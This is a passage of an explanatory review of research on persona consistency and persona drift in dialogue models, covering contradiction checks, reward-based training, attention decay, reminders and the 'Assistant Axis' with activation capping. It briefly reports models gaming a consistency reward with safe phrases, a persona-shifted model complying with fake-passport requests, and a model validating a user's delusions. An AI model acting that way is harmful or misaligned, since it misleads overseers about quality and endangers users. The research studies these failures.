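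The listener cut contradictions by 47 to 58 percent, so the generators evidently encoded persona information that was not reflected in their replies. The explicit check removed far more, although it again benefited from training on the same kind of labels. Human judges scored the consistency of TransferTransfo's single replies to Persona-Chat messages at 0.61 with the listener and 0.53 without it, on a scale from −1 to 1. They found the replies about equally engaging.

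### Training against contradictions

Re-ranking leaves the generator as it was, so the system must produce several candidates and check them every time it replies. The alternative is to use labelled contradictions during training. Unlikelihood training does this by adding a second term to the loss. For a word $y^-$ in a reply that the model should avoid, training reduces

$$-\log\big(1 - p(y^-)\big)$$

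Unlikelihood training penalises each word in a reply labelled as a contradiction by −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model gives "steak" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01. At a probability of 0.9 it is 2.3, so training pushes hardest against the contradictions that the model is most likely to produce. Margaret Li and colleagues applied the method to inconsistent dialogue in *Don't Say That!* (2020). Kim and colleagues object that it needs labelled contradictions from the target dialogues, which are expensive to collect.

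Song and colleagues used the NLI classifier as a source of rewards instead. Their generator writes a whole reply, and the classifier compares it with each profile sentence. If $E_i$ is the classifier's confidence that the reply agrees with sentence $i$, and $C_j$ its confidence that the reply contradicts sentence $j$, the consistency reward is

$$R_{\text{cons}} = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

With a vegetarian's profile, a reply about a lentil curry might have a consistency reward $R_{\text{cons}}$ of $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$, and one about a steak $0.02 - 0.90 = -0.88$. A second network estimates the probability $R_{\text{nat}}$ that a person wrote the reply, and the total reward is $0.4\,R_{\text{nat}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{cons}}$. Reinforcement learning then makes the words of highly rewarded replies more probable. Only complete replies have rewards, so the system scores each word by completing the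 reply in five ways after it and averaging their rewards.

| Version | Contradict the profile | Agree with it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with profile | 12.08% | 13.23% | 34.5 |
| With consistency reward only | 7.19% | 17.13% | 41.3 |
| With both rewards | 5.56% | 19.07% | 29.9 |

The consistency reward alone made the language worse and less varied, presumably because the generator could score well with a few safe phrases about the profile. Adding the naturalness reward fixed both problems and reduced contradictions further. The classifier's accuracy mattered surprisingly little. With a simpler classifier that had 81 percent accuracy instead of 89, contradictions were only slightly more common, at 5.93 percent.

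Song and colleagues sensibly measured these rates with a different classifier from the two that supplied the rewards, but all three were trained on Dialogue NLI and may share its mistakes. Human judges couldn't confirm the gain directly because they labelled most of the sampled replies neutral. When the researchers instead asked them to score replies from each of the classifier's three categories, the scores broadly matched the classifier's labels.

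### Large language models still contradict their profiles

Lee, Choi and Lee (2025), in *MoCoRP*, show why training gives a model few examples of using a profile. They ran an NLI classifier over pairs of profile sentences and replies in the ConvAI2 training data and found that 84 percent were neutral. The reply followed from the profile sentence in 14 percent of pairs and contradicted it in 1.8 percent, though some of those contradictions may be the classifier's errors.

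MoCoRP trains the generator, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer called BART, to predict these relations. The encoder reads the profile and the conversation, with a marker in front of each profile sentence. From each marker, the model predicts whether the coming reply will agree with that sentence, contradict it or be neutral. Training moves these predictions closer to the classifier's output for the real reply. The model averages its predictions into a single list of numbers and adds them to the decoder's starting point, so that they guide which facts the reply uses from the beginning. Each round of training also includes some Dialogue NLI pairs, because the conversations contain few contradictions.

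For the consistency score, a reply gains one point for each profile sentence it agrees with and loses one for each it contradicts. On ConvAI2, TransferTransfo scored 12.59, ordinary BART 15.04 and the best version of MoCoRP 16.06. Replacing the older model with a newer one helped more than training BART on relations, which supports the view that better models will make replies more consistent. The scores came from the same classifier that guided MoCoRP's training.

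For larger models, Lee and colleagues tried a method that leaves the network unchanged. One copy of the model drafts a reply, the classifier labels each profile sentence by its relation to the draft, and a second copy writes the final reply with those labels in its prompt. The labels made little difference once the models had also been trained to prefer real replies over random ones. The score rose from 18.57 to 18.62 for Mistral (7 billion parameters) and from 17.35 to 17.78 for Llama 3 (8 billion), but fell from 21.20 to 20.70 for Qwen2 (half a billion). Qwen2 still scored highest, although it was by far the smallest of the three. Replies score higher when they mention the profile, so a high score can mean that the model talks about itself a lot.

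Longer conversations give a model more chances to go wrong. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models play a chat partner, a student and a therapy patient. Developers use simulated people like these to train and test tutors and counselling systems. The prompts reminded the models to stay faithful to their roles, and the software regenerated any reply in which a model forgot its role.

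A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, judged the conversations on three measures. *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that agree with the assigned persona. *Line-to-line consistency* is the share that don't contradict any of the speaker's earlier lines. For *Q&A consistency*, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona and checks the speaker's answers as the conversation goes on.

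In open conversation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency but 0.99 on line-to-line consistency. Many of its lines conflicted with the assigned character, but hardly any conflicted with what the model had said earlier. One persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and is a brewery's sustainability coordinator. In conversation he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, then describes a rescue from a cliff. A check that compared Ethan's lines only with one another would pass this conversation.

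Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning over whole conversations. The model plays the persona in conversation with a fixed partner, and the judge scores each of the model's lines 1 if it agrees with the persona and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes the rewarded lines more probable while limiting how far the model changes in one step. Because the model sees the whole conversation so far, it can learn to stay in character after many turns.

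Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 37.6 percent for patients and 20.6 percent for students. If these gains are relative to the model's earlier scores, the final scores were roughly 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99. PPO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations and a method that learned from fixed examples of good and bad lines, and it remained effective in longer dialogues. The gains are large, but the training rewarded the same measure that the researchers report. They also had people rate ten dialogues from the trained models, and say that the ratings support the gains.

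Consistency can also be the wrong goal. Language models playing depressed patients tend to recover after a few kind words, which makes them useless for training counsellors, but a patient who never improves, whatever the counsellor does, is also unrealistic. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency reward may penalise justified changes of mind.

The evidence so far favours some form of check or extra training, at least for models with around 8 billion parameters. Better models have reduced the problem, but one of this size still contradicted its persona in more than a third of its lines, despite a detailed profile and explicit reminders. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable, and none of these experiments tests how often they contradict a profile.

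### Contradictions that the checks miss

An agent can contradict itself without contradicting its profile. *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose profile mentions two cats, a cabin, kayaking and the colour blue. Asked about its family, the agent says it is the grandfather of four children. Asked again, it says it might be single all its life. Both answers fit the profile, which doesn't mention family, so the contradiction can be found only by comparing the second answer with the first.

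Liu and colleagues add a suitable fact before the agent replies. Their system searches a large collection of profile sentences and scores each one by its relevance to the question, $r$, its conflict with the existing profile, $c$, and its agreement with that profile, $e$:

$$\text{score} = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,(1 - c) + 0.10\,e$$

The system adds the selected sentence to the profile for that reply. If it kept the sentence for later turns, the agent could give the same answer when the question came up again.

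Comparing sentences in pairs can miss contradictions that only appear across three or more sentences. Suppose an agent says "I have two children", then "My son is six" and finally "My daughters are at university". Any two of these sentences could be true together, but all three can't, since a son and two or more daughters make at least three children. Welleck and colleagues explicitly leave out contradictions that need more than two sentences. The line-to-line measure of Abdulhai and colleagues is also defined over pairs, although their judge is given the whole conversation and might detect the contradiction.

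Their prompt-to-line measure has the opposite problem, because the judge sees each line without its context. In Ethan's conversation, the judge marked only the first two of his five lines as contradictions. In the other three he keeps describing his work for the invented charity, but each line sounds plausible for someone who cares about nature. The conversation therefore scored 0.6, although nearly all of it was about a job Ethan doesn't have. The Q&A measure is also weak, because the model has the persona in its prompt again when it answers the questions, so it can copy the right answer even if it has just been talking as somebody else.

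A classifier's mistakes also depend on its training examples. Most contradictions in Dialogue NLI come from rules that swap a value or a relation, and people may contradict themselves in less obvious ways. Nie and colleagues (2021) had people write contradictions for DECODE, a dataset that Lee and colleagues mention as an alternative. Training on these should expose a classifier to more varied wording, but deliberate contradictions may still be clearer than those a chatbot makes by accident.

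### Whether judges agree

People don't always agree on what is consistent. When 30 annotators rated excerpts for Abdulhai and colleagues, pairs of them gave the same verdict about 73 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since their Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.30, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model judge agreed with people 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. (The paper's text gives lower values than its tables, with a kappa of 0.06 among people and 0.40 between the judge and people.) On the Q&A measure in open conversation, the judge and the annotators agreed only 49.6 percent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. When people disagree this much, researchers can't use their ratings to show that an automatic judge is very accurate.

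It is easier to check a reply against facts than against a personality. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge whether a reply suits a personality. In the easier test, each model scored the same reply against a trait, such as high agreeableness, and against its opposite. GPT-5.4 gave the right trait the higher score in 97 percent of cases, but Llama 3.1 did so in only 55 percent. If both judged the same cases, GPT-5.4 was right and Llama 3.1 wrong in at least 42 percent of them.

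On the harder test, the wrong alternatives were close to the right one, such as a reply written for a different trait in the same situation. The judge had to score the right match above two wrong ones. Random scores without ties would do this a third of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 45 percent of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 27 percent and Llama in 4 percent. Results also shifted when the researchers changed the rating scale from five points to seven or adjusted the judge's randomness. Judges tended to give high marks to fluent, helpful replies that were out of character.

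Li and colleagues propose replacing the single rating with three narrower questions about what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person and how it is worded. Their method, PRISM, averages the probabilities that the judge gives to the answer "fits the persona" across the three questions. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, success on the harder test rose from 36.5 to 68.2 percent, well above what GPT-5.4 achieved with ordinary ratings.

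Part of this gain probably comes from the finer scale. A judge limited to five points often gives two replies the same score, and the test counts a tie as a failure. Averaged probabilities almost never tie. On a second measure, which gives half credit for a tie, Qwen improved less, from 71.7 to 80.9 percent. PRISM also needs access to the judge's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models.

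## Why agents lose their identity as a conversation goes on

An agent that begins in character may leave it ten turns later, even though the same profile is still in its input. When this happens gradually, it is called persona drift, and there are three main explanations for it. The agent may copy its partner, whose words make up about half of the conversation. The profile may lose influence because it stays the same length while the rest of the input grows. Or the model may return to the default character its developers trained into it.

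These explanations make different predictions. An agent that copies its partner should come to resemble that partner, while one that returns to its default should become the same helpful assistant whoever it talks to. If the profile loses influence, drift should increase with the length of the text that follows the profile.

### Speaking as the partner

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, studied mistaken identity, in which an agent speaks as if it were its partner or another character. They fine-tuned a version of the chatbot BlenderBot on LIGHT, a collection of about 8,500 fantasy role-play conversations in which each player has a name, a character description and a setting. In one example, the agent plays a guest in a barn, and a thief greets it as a friend. The agent replies, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" At the point of the mistake, the model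 gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations with each version of the system and marked every reply in which the agent mistook its identity.

| System | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, reading the last 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| BlenderBot, reading 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Unlikelihood training, worst word only | 7.13% | 39.4% |
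| Unlikelihood training, all wrong words | 10.51% | 43.0% |
| Re-ranking alone | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Second look at the profile, 128 tokens | 4.82% | 28.4% |
| Second look at the profile, 1,024 tokens | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Second look at the profile (128 tokens) and re-ranking | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| People | 1.34% | about 5% |

A rate of 6.45 percent sounds low, but an agent has several chances to go wrong in each conversation. If it makes a mistake in each reply with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one mistake in $n$ replies is

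$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.0645$, this gives 33 percent after six replies and 37 percent after seven, on either side of the 35.1 percent that the crowdworkers found. The best system's rate of 2.23 percent gives 13 and 15 percent. For people the formula predicts 8 to 9 percent, more than the observed 5, so their mistakes may cluster in a few conversations. (Shuster and colleagues do mention that some crowdworkers play their parts better than others.)

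Giving BlenderBot a longer input did not lower its error rate. BlenderBot reads only the last 128 tokens, so the character description soon drops out as the conversation grows. With 1,024 tokens, the whole description and conversation fit in every case, and the error rate still rose slightly. That rise could easily be chance with 100 conversations per system, but there is no sign of the large improvement one would expect if the missing description were the main cause.

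Shuster and colleagues mapped the ordinary model's attention in one example. The model spread its attention over the description and the conversation, mostly on words that also appeared in the reply, and gave almost none to the characters' names. A longer input keeps the agent's name available, but it also contains more of the partner's words, and the model still has to identify which words matter.

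Their remedy adds another attention step to the decoder. In the ordinary step, the weights over the profile and the conversation together add up to 1, so weight on the conversation leaves less for the profile. The added step attends only to the profile, including both characters' names and the setting, so its weights add up to 1 over that text however long the conversation gets. The step reuses the existing parameters, so it doesn't make the model larger.

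Whether an extra attention step helps a model stay in character depends on which text it attends to. An automatic classifier that reads a reply in context and picks the speaker from 427 possible characters was right for 92.8 percent of human replies and 88.4 percent of the long-input model's replies. Attending again to the profile and the conversation together left the model's score at 88.3 percent, but attending again to the profile alone raised it to 91.8, and a second round raised it to 92.6. There was no gain when the model's own attention weights chose the text for the extra step. This makes sense, because a model that could already find the relevant words wouldn't need the extra step.

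Unlikelihood training, which penalised words that led the classifier to the wrong character, failed for a different reason. Shuster and colleagues suspect that the penalty missed too many of the ways a model can speak as the wrong character. For example, a model that has learned to avoid "I am your thief" can still say that it has come for the silver. The extra attention step instead gives the model the right identity each time it produces a word.

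In another failed remedy, the researchers trained the generator to name the speaker as well as write the reply. It learned to pick the right character 87.4 percent of the time, but crowdworkers found mistaken identity in 10 percent of its replies. A model can therefore have information about who is speaking and still reply as the wrong character. Kim and colleagues similarly found that their imagined listener drew out persona information that the generators had but didn't use.

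Re-ranking candidate responses with the classifier did little by itself, probably because the candidates were too similar to include a good one. It worked much better when the generator processed the profile a second time. People also rated most of the systems that did this as more engaging than the original system.

Large language models make a similar mistake when they talk to each other. One agent gradually mirrors the other's language and stance, which Luo and Laban (2026) call echoing in *SPASM*. They trace part of the problem to how software stores the conversation. A shared transcript has only one set of labels, but each line is one agent's own words and the other agent's partner's words. Their software stores each line under a neutral speaker name, then relabels every line as SELF or PARTNER before each agent replies. Wolf and colleagues (2019) used a related method, giving each word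 an embedding for its source.

Luo and Laban tested the relabelling with 50 personas, three conversations each and three language models. Before the conversation, they asked each agent about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and they repeated the questions as it went on. If $E(A^{(0)})$ is the embedding of the first answer and $E(A^{(t)})$ that of the answer at turn $t$, the drift is

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

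Relabelling reduced drift in all three models, and human checkers found no echoing. Relabelling doesn't change the length of the conversation or the content of the profile, so the echoing must have come largely from confusion over who said what. Some drift remained, which needs another explanation.

### A profile that loses influence

Developers usually put a persona in the system prompt, text placed before the conversation that users don't see. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long this text keeps its effect. They wrote 100 system prompts, some describing a character and others setting a rule such as "Always reply in French". Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with a different prompt, then talked to each other for eight rounds.

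To test the agent at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question and scored the answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. This avoids disagreements among judges, but it only works for instructions that a program can check. Across 200 conversations, the agents followed their own prompts less and less over the eight rounds.

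The agents also began to follow their partners' prompts, which they had never seen. An agent whose partner had been told to be joyful, for example, could pick up the joy only from the partner's messages, so copying accounts for part of the change. Li and colleagues conclude from a further test, in which the partner had no prompt, that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift.

Their own explanation is attention decay, in which the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the model's attention. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, and the system prompt $s$ has $|s|$ tokens, the prompt's share is

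$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

If the model attended equally to every token, a 50-token prompt would get 25 percent of the attention when the context reached 200 tokens and 2.5 percent when it reached 2,000. Each new token would reduce the prompt's share, whether the user or the agent wrote it.

In the measurements, however, the prompt's share stayed nearly flat while the agent was writing a reply and dropped sharply between replies. The partner's messages therefore seem to matter more than length alone. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical account for a simplified transformer. If the embeddings of the prompt's tokens lie in a narrow region, the tokens the model generates from them stay close to that region, while a partner's words can fall outside it and widen it. The prompt then accounts for a smaller part of what the model is working from.

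The evidence that attention decay causes drift is suggestive but thin. The published attention curves come from one attention head in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, while the drift scores come from the 70-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues say they have shown only that the two occur together.

They also tried to reverse the decay with split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. The agents then followed their prompts better, but their scores on a general knowledge test fell as the intervention became stronger. Repeating the prompt before the partner's messages worked about as well, with a similar loss of knowledge, and did better late in the conversation, but it used up much of the available context. Both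 results show that more attention to the prompt makes a model follow it more closely, but they don't establish that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention might also overcome a tendency to copy.

### When to remind a model, and of what

Most developers can't change a commercial model's attention, but they can send it reminders. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminders in 1,200 conversations. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four language models rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

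Some agents received reminders on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, and others received one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its starting value. The reminder was the complete persona, a general two-sentence request to stay in character, or a new instruction that a separate model wrote after comparing the student's current symptoms with the earlier ones. Each reminder stayed in the input for only one reply.

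| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| General request, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| General request, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

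The percentages refer to the period after the eighth turn, when reminders could start to have an effect. Without reminders, the student lost nearly three quarters of its measured symptoms, and roughly 8 of the 20 points were lost by the eighth turn. An adaptive schedule, which waited for drift to appear, had no clear advantage over a fixed one. It also typically used more reminders, with agents receiving four or five general requests or complete personas instead of three.

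The reminder's content matters more. "You have stopped losing your train of thought" identifies what the model should change, whereas a request to stay in character leaves the model to work that out. The 87 percent figure probably overstates how well the specific instructions work, because the model that wrote them saw the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that make up the final score. It could therefore correct what the judges would measure next. Leins and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

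The effect of a reminder was also brief. When reminders repeated the complete persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 across intervals without one, although the second figure includes the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. This fits the view that a profile loses influence as it gets further back in the conversation. But as the symptoms faded, the simulated student also became more attentive and organised, which is how a helpful assistant usually talks. A real student might also mention fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on from the worst lesson of the day, and the study has no human conversations for comparison.

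### The pull of the default character

If a model returns to its default, its replies should become more like those it gives without a persona. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this over more than 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and each model also had the same conversations without a persona.

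The users' messages came from two fixed lists, one of interview questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" and one of real users' requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from the character's towards those of the model without a persona.

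The wording changed in the same way. Early on, Gemini's replies as Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, were full of words such as "magnificent", while its ordinary replies contained phrases such as "as an AI". As the conversations went on, phrases typical of the characters became rarer and phrases typical of the plain models more common. By the last round, 41 percent fewer word patterns distinguished the characters' replies from those of the plain models.

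The models had not exceeded their context limits, since the longest conversation for each had only between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. Copying is also an unlikely cause, because a list of questions and recipe requests gives the agent no other character to copy.

However, a profile that loses its influence would produce the same result. If Lestat's profile has no effect on the next reply, the model answers as it would without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues themselves suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description, so the model returns to its prior habits. Better evidence for a separate pull towards the assistant is that characters faded faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked about the character, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of tokens. A request for a recipe seems to bring out the model's assistant behaviour, while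 a question about a favourite book gives it more opportunity to answer as Lestat. But answers to questions about the character's own background got worse at a similar rate in both kinds of conversation. Larger models drifted less, but all of the largest ones still drifted.

### The Assistant Axis

Measurements of a model's internal activity make the idea of a default character more precise. A network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They used these vectors to monitor and change a model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters.

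They had three models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Five different prompts for each role gave 1,200 answers per role, and the models also answered the questions as themselves. After dropping the answers that didn't fit the role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role. If $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average for the ordinary model, $\bar h_r$ the average for role $r$ and $R$ the number of roles, the Assistant Axis is the difference

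$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

A reply's position is the projection of its activations onto this direction. A high value means the model is operating much as it does by default. Roles like reviewer and consultant lie near the high end, and roles like ghost and bard lie near the low end.

When the researchers looked for the main way in which the roles differ from each other, without using the default answers, they found nearly the same direction in all three models. This suggests that the direction is not simply a product of the subtraction. Adding $v$ to a model's activations also changes what the model does. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

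The direction partly exists before a model is trained as an assistant. Pushing two untuned models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports Marks and colleagues' description of the Assistant as one of the characters a model can already simulate.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Qwen, Gemma and Llama stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about the user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. Demands that the models describe their own experience moved them away from it, but requests for a checklist or an explanation did not.

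The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. Position therefore depends more on what the user has just asked than on the model's previous position, which is hard to reconcile with a slow, steady loss of influence. However, the user's message depends on the earlier conversation, so a conversation can still move a model gradually.

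The pull also affects assigned characters. In one example, a user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information, and the model's position fell sharply. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, but requests for ordinary investment advice raised it again. By the end, the model was back in its usual range and, in half of the samples, refused to help with a fake passport. It had complied with every earlier request of that kind.

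To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, $\tau$. They call the method activation capping, and it changes the activations $h$ only when the projection falls below the minimum:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, a reply at position 7 stays as it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. At position 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves the reply up to 5. The researchers applied the formula at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

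Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. In one conversation, the uncapped Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real", while the capped version was more cautious. Capping is a good way to keep a model in its assistant role, but it does not help the model maintain another character, such as a vampire, and would probably pull that character's replies towards the default.

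### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu's users talked to the models for 15 turns at most, but coding agents can work for thousands of steps. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people and tested whether models still answered like the default assistant after reading those sessions. In a new chat, a model typically says it has no favourite programming language. After a long session, it may choose Python and explain why.

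The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked a question in the copy and then deleted the copy, so that no question affected the rest of the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. A judge scored each answer from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

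In the main comparison, 23 models read parts of one session of 9,643 steps. On five questions about coding, 17 of them were at least 0.30 points less like the assistant after the session than after filler. This gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly more like the assistant after the session. An extension in September 2026 found just as wide a spread among newer models, with a gap of 1.20 for Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. Neither the developer nor training for step-by-step reasoning predicted which models would drift.

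The filler was as long as the session, so length alone can't explain the gap. Copying is a more likely explanation, since all 23 models were reading a transcript that Claude had written and may have picked up its informal first-person style. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work had a similar effect, so the models were responding to this kind of text in general, not to the history of one project.

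The models that drifted still identified themselves correctly but talked about themselves more freely. Among six of them, questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09, compared with 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?" The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different developers disagreed even on whether the average was above zero, although they agreed on which models drifted more.

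When a session becomes too long, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03 points, probably because drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through the session, and declined slightly afterwards. What remains after compaction is still coding work, and even unrelated coding work is enough to shift a model's style.

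Restating the persona worked much better. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed a correctly formatted answer. This raised nearly all models' scores on the coding questions close to the maximum. But the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly gives the answer to a question about its favourite language. It also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, and on other formatting tasks, a similar exchange without any persona helped just as much. The reminder seems to make models follow instructions more closely in general, whatever caused them to drift.

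### Which observations separate the explanations

Several of these results fit all three explanations. An agent may drift further from its persona as the conversation goes on because it has read more of its partner's words, because the profile is further back, or because it has had more time to return to its default. A reminder of the persona should help in each case, so its success does little to identify the cause. The following observations are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

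| Observation | Copying the partner | Profile loses influence | Return to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take on the partner's role or hidden instruction | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Relabelling the speakers ends echoing | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Characters come to resemble the model without a persona | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Characters fade faster in task requests of equal length | Not expected | Not from length alone | Expected |
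| Real coding sessions move assistants away from their default more than filler does | Expected | Not from length alone | Not expected |

None of the explanations in the table accounts for every case. Copying can't explain why Lestat turns into an assistant while answering a list of recipe requests, and a return to the default can't explain why a guest turns into a thief.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, observed both copying and default behaviour in one experiment. They had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into the model's own style, whatever the topic. The same happened when neither side had a position to defend. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual style, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku changed little, and its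 partners moved towards its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partner's style. How far an agent drifts therefore depends partly on its partner, and a test with one partner may not predict its behaviour with another.

The idea that a profile loses influence is the hardest to test separately, because it leaves open what should take the profile's place. A weakened profile probably lets the other two causes operate, so that the partner's words or the model's trained habits replace it, depending on the conversation. Even then, the model may still remember the persona. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models described their personas correctly when asked, although their behaviour in open conversation had drifted. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an incident in which a long-running agent stopped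 speaking as its persona, although the persona was still present in the conversation. This is a single case, but it matches what Shuster and colleagues found when they trained a generator to name the speaker, and it suggests that asking an agent who it is makes a poor test for drift.

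## Does a persona make replies more informative and engaging?

An agent can keep its identity through a long conversation and still be dull company. Researchers hoped that a persona would help with this too, since a model with something specific to say about itself has less need of replies that fit any question. The Twitter experiment of Li and colleagues contains a good example. To the question "What company do you work for?", the model without speakers replied "I work for a company." When the model answered as ten particular users, five of the replies named a kind of work, including customer service, a cafe and a gas station. (One user still worked "for a company", and another didn't know.)

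Informativeness is the amount of specific content in a reply, and it differs from variety. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) illustrates varied but uninformative replies with "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you". An agent can also give replies that carry some information but lack variety, such as telling everyone that it likes music and never mentioning jazz.

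### Penalising dull replies without a persona

Li and colleagues tried to make replies more informative without using personas. In their 2015 paper on dull replies, they left the model unchanged but scored its candidate replies differently, favouring those that make the question easier to guess. "I don't know" is a probable answer to "How old are you?", but *Teaching Machines to Converse* points out that it could answer almost anything, so nobody could guess the question from it. "Twenty-five" makes the question much easier to guess.

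Mutual information measures how strongly a message $x$ and a reply $y$ go together:

$$\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term lowers the score of any reply that is common whatever the message. Li and colleagues give that term a weight $\lambda$, so the score becomes $\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$. By Bayes' theorem, $\log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid y)$. Substituting this, and dropping $\log p(x)$ because it is the same for every candidate, gives

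$$\text{score}(y) = (1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y)$$

The second term comes from another model trained to predict messages from replies. In this example $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first column has the subtitle model's real scores for "How old are you?", and the second has invented scores.

| Reply | Reply given message | Message given reply | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | −0.79 | −3.0 | −1.90 |
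| I'm fine | −1.06 | −2.8 | −1.93 |
| Twenty-five | −1.64 | −1.2 | −1.42 |

"Twenty-five" moves from last place to first. The system can compute the second term only for a complete reply, so it generates a long list of candidates in the ordinary way and then re-ranks them. The version with $\log p(y)$ works word by word, but it penalises fluent language as well as dull language, so it produced ungrammatical sentences until Li and colleagues limited the penalty to the first few words.

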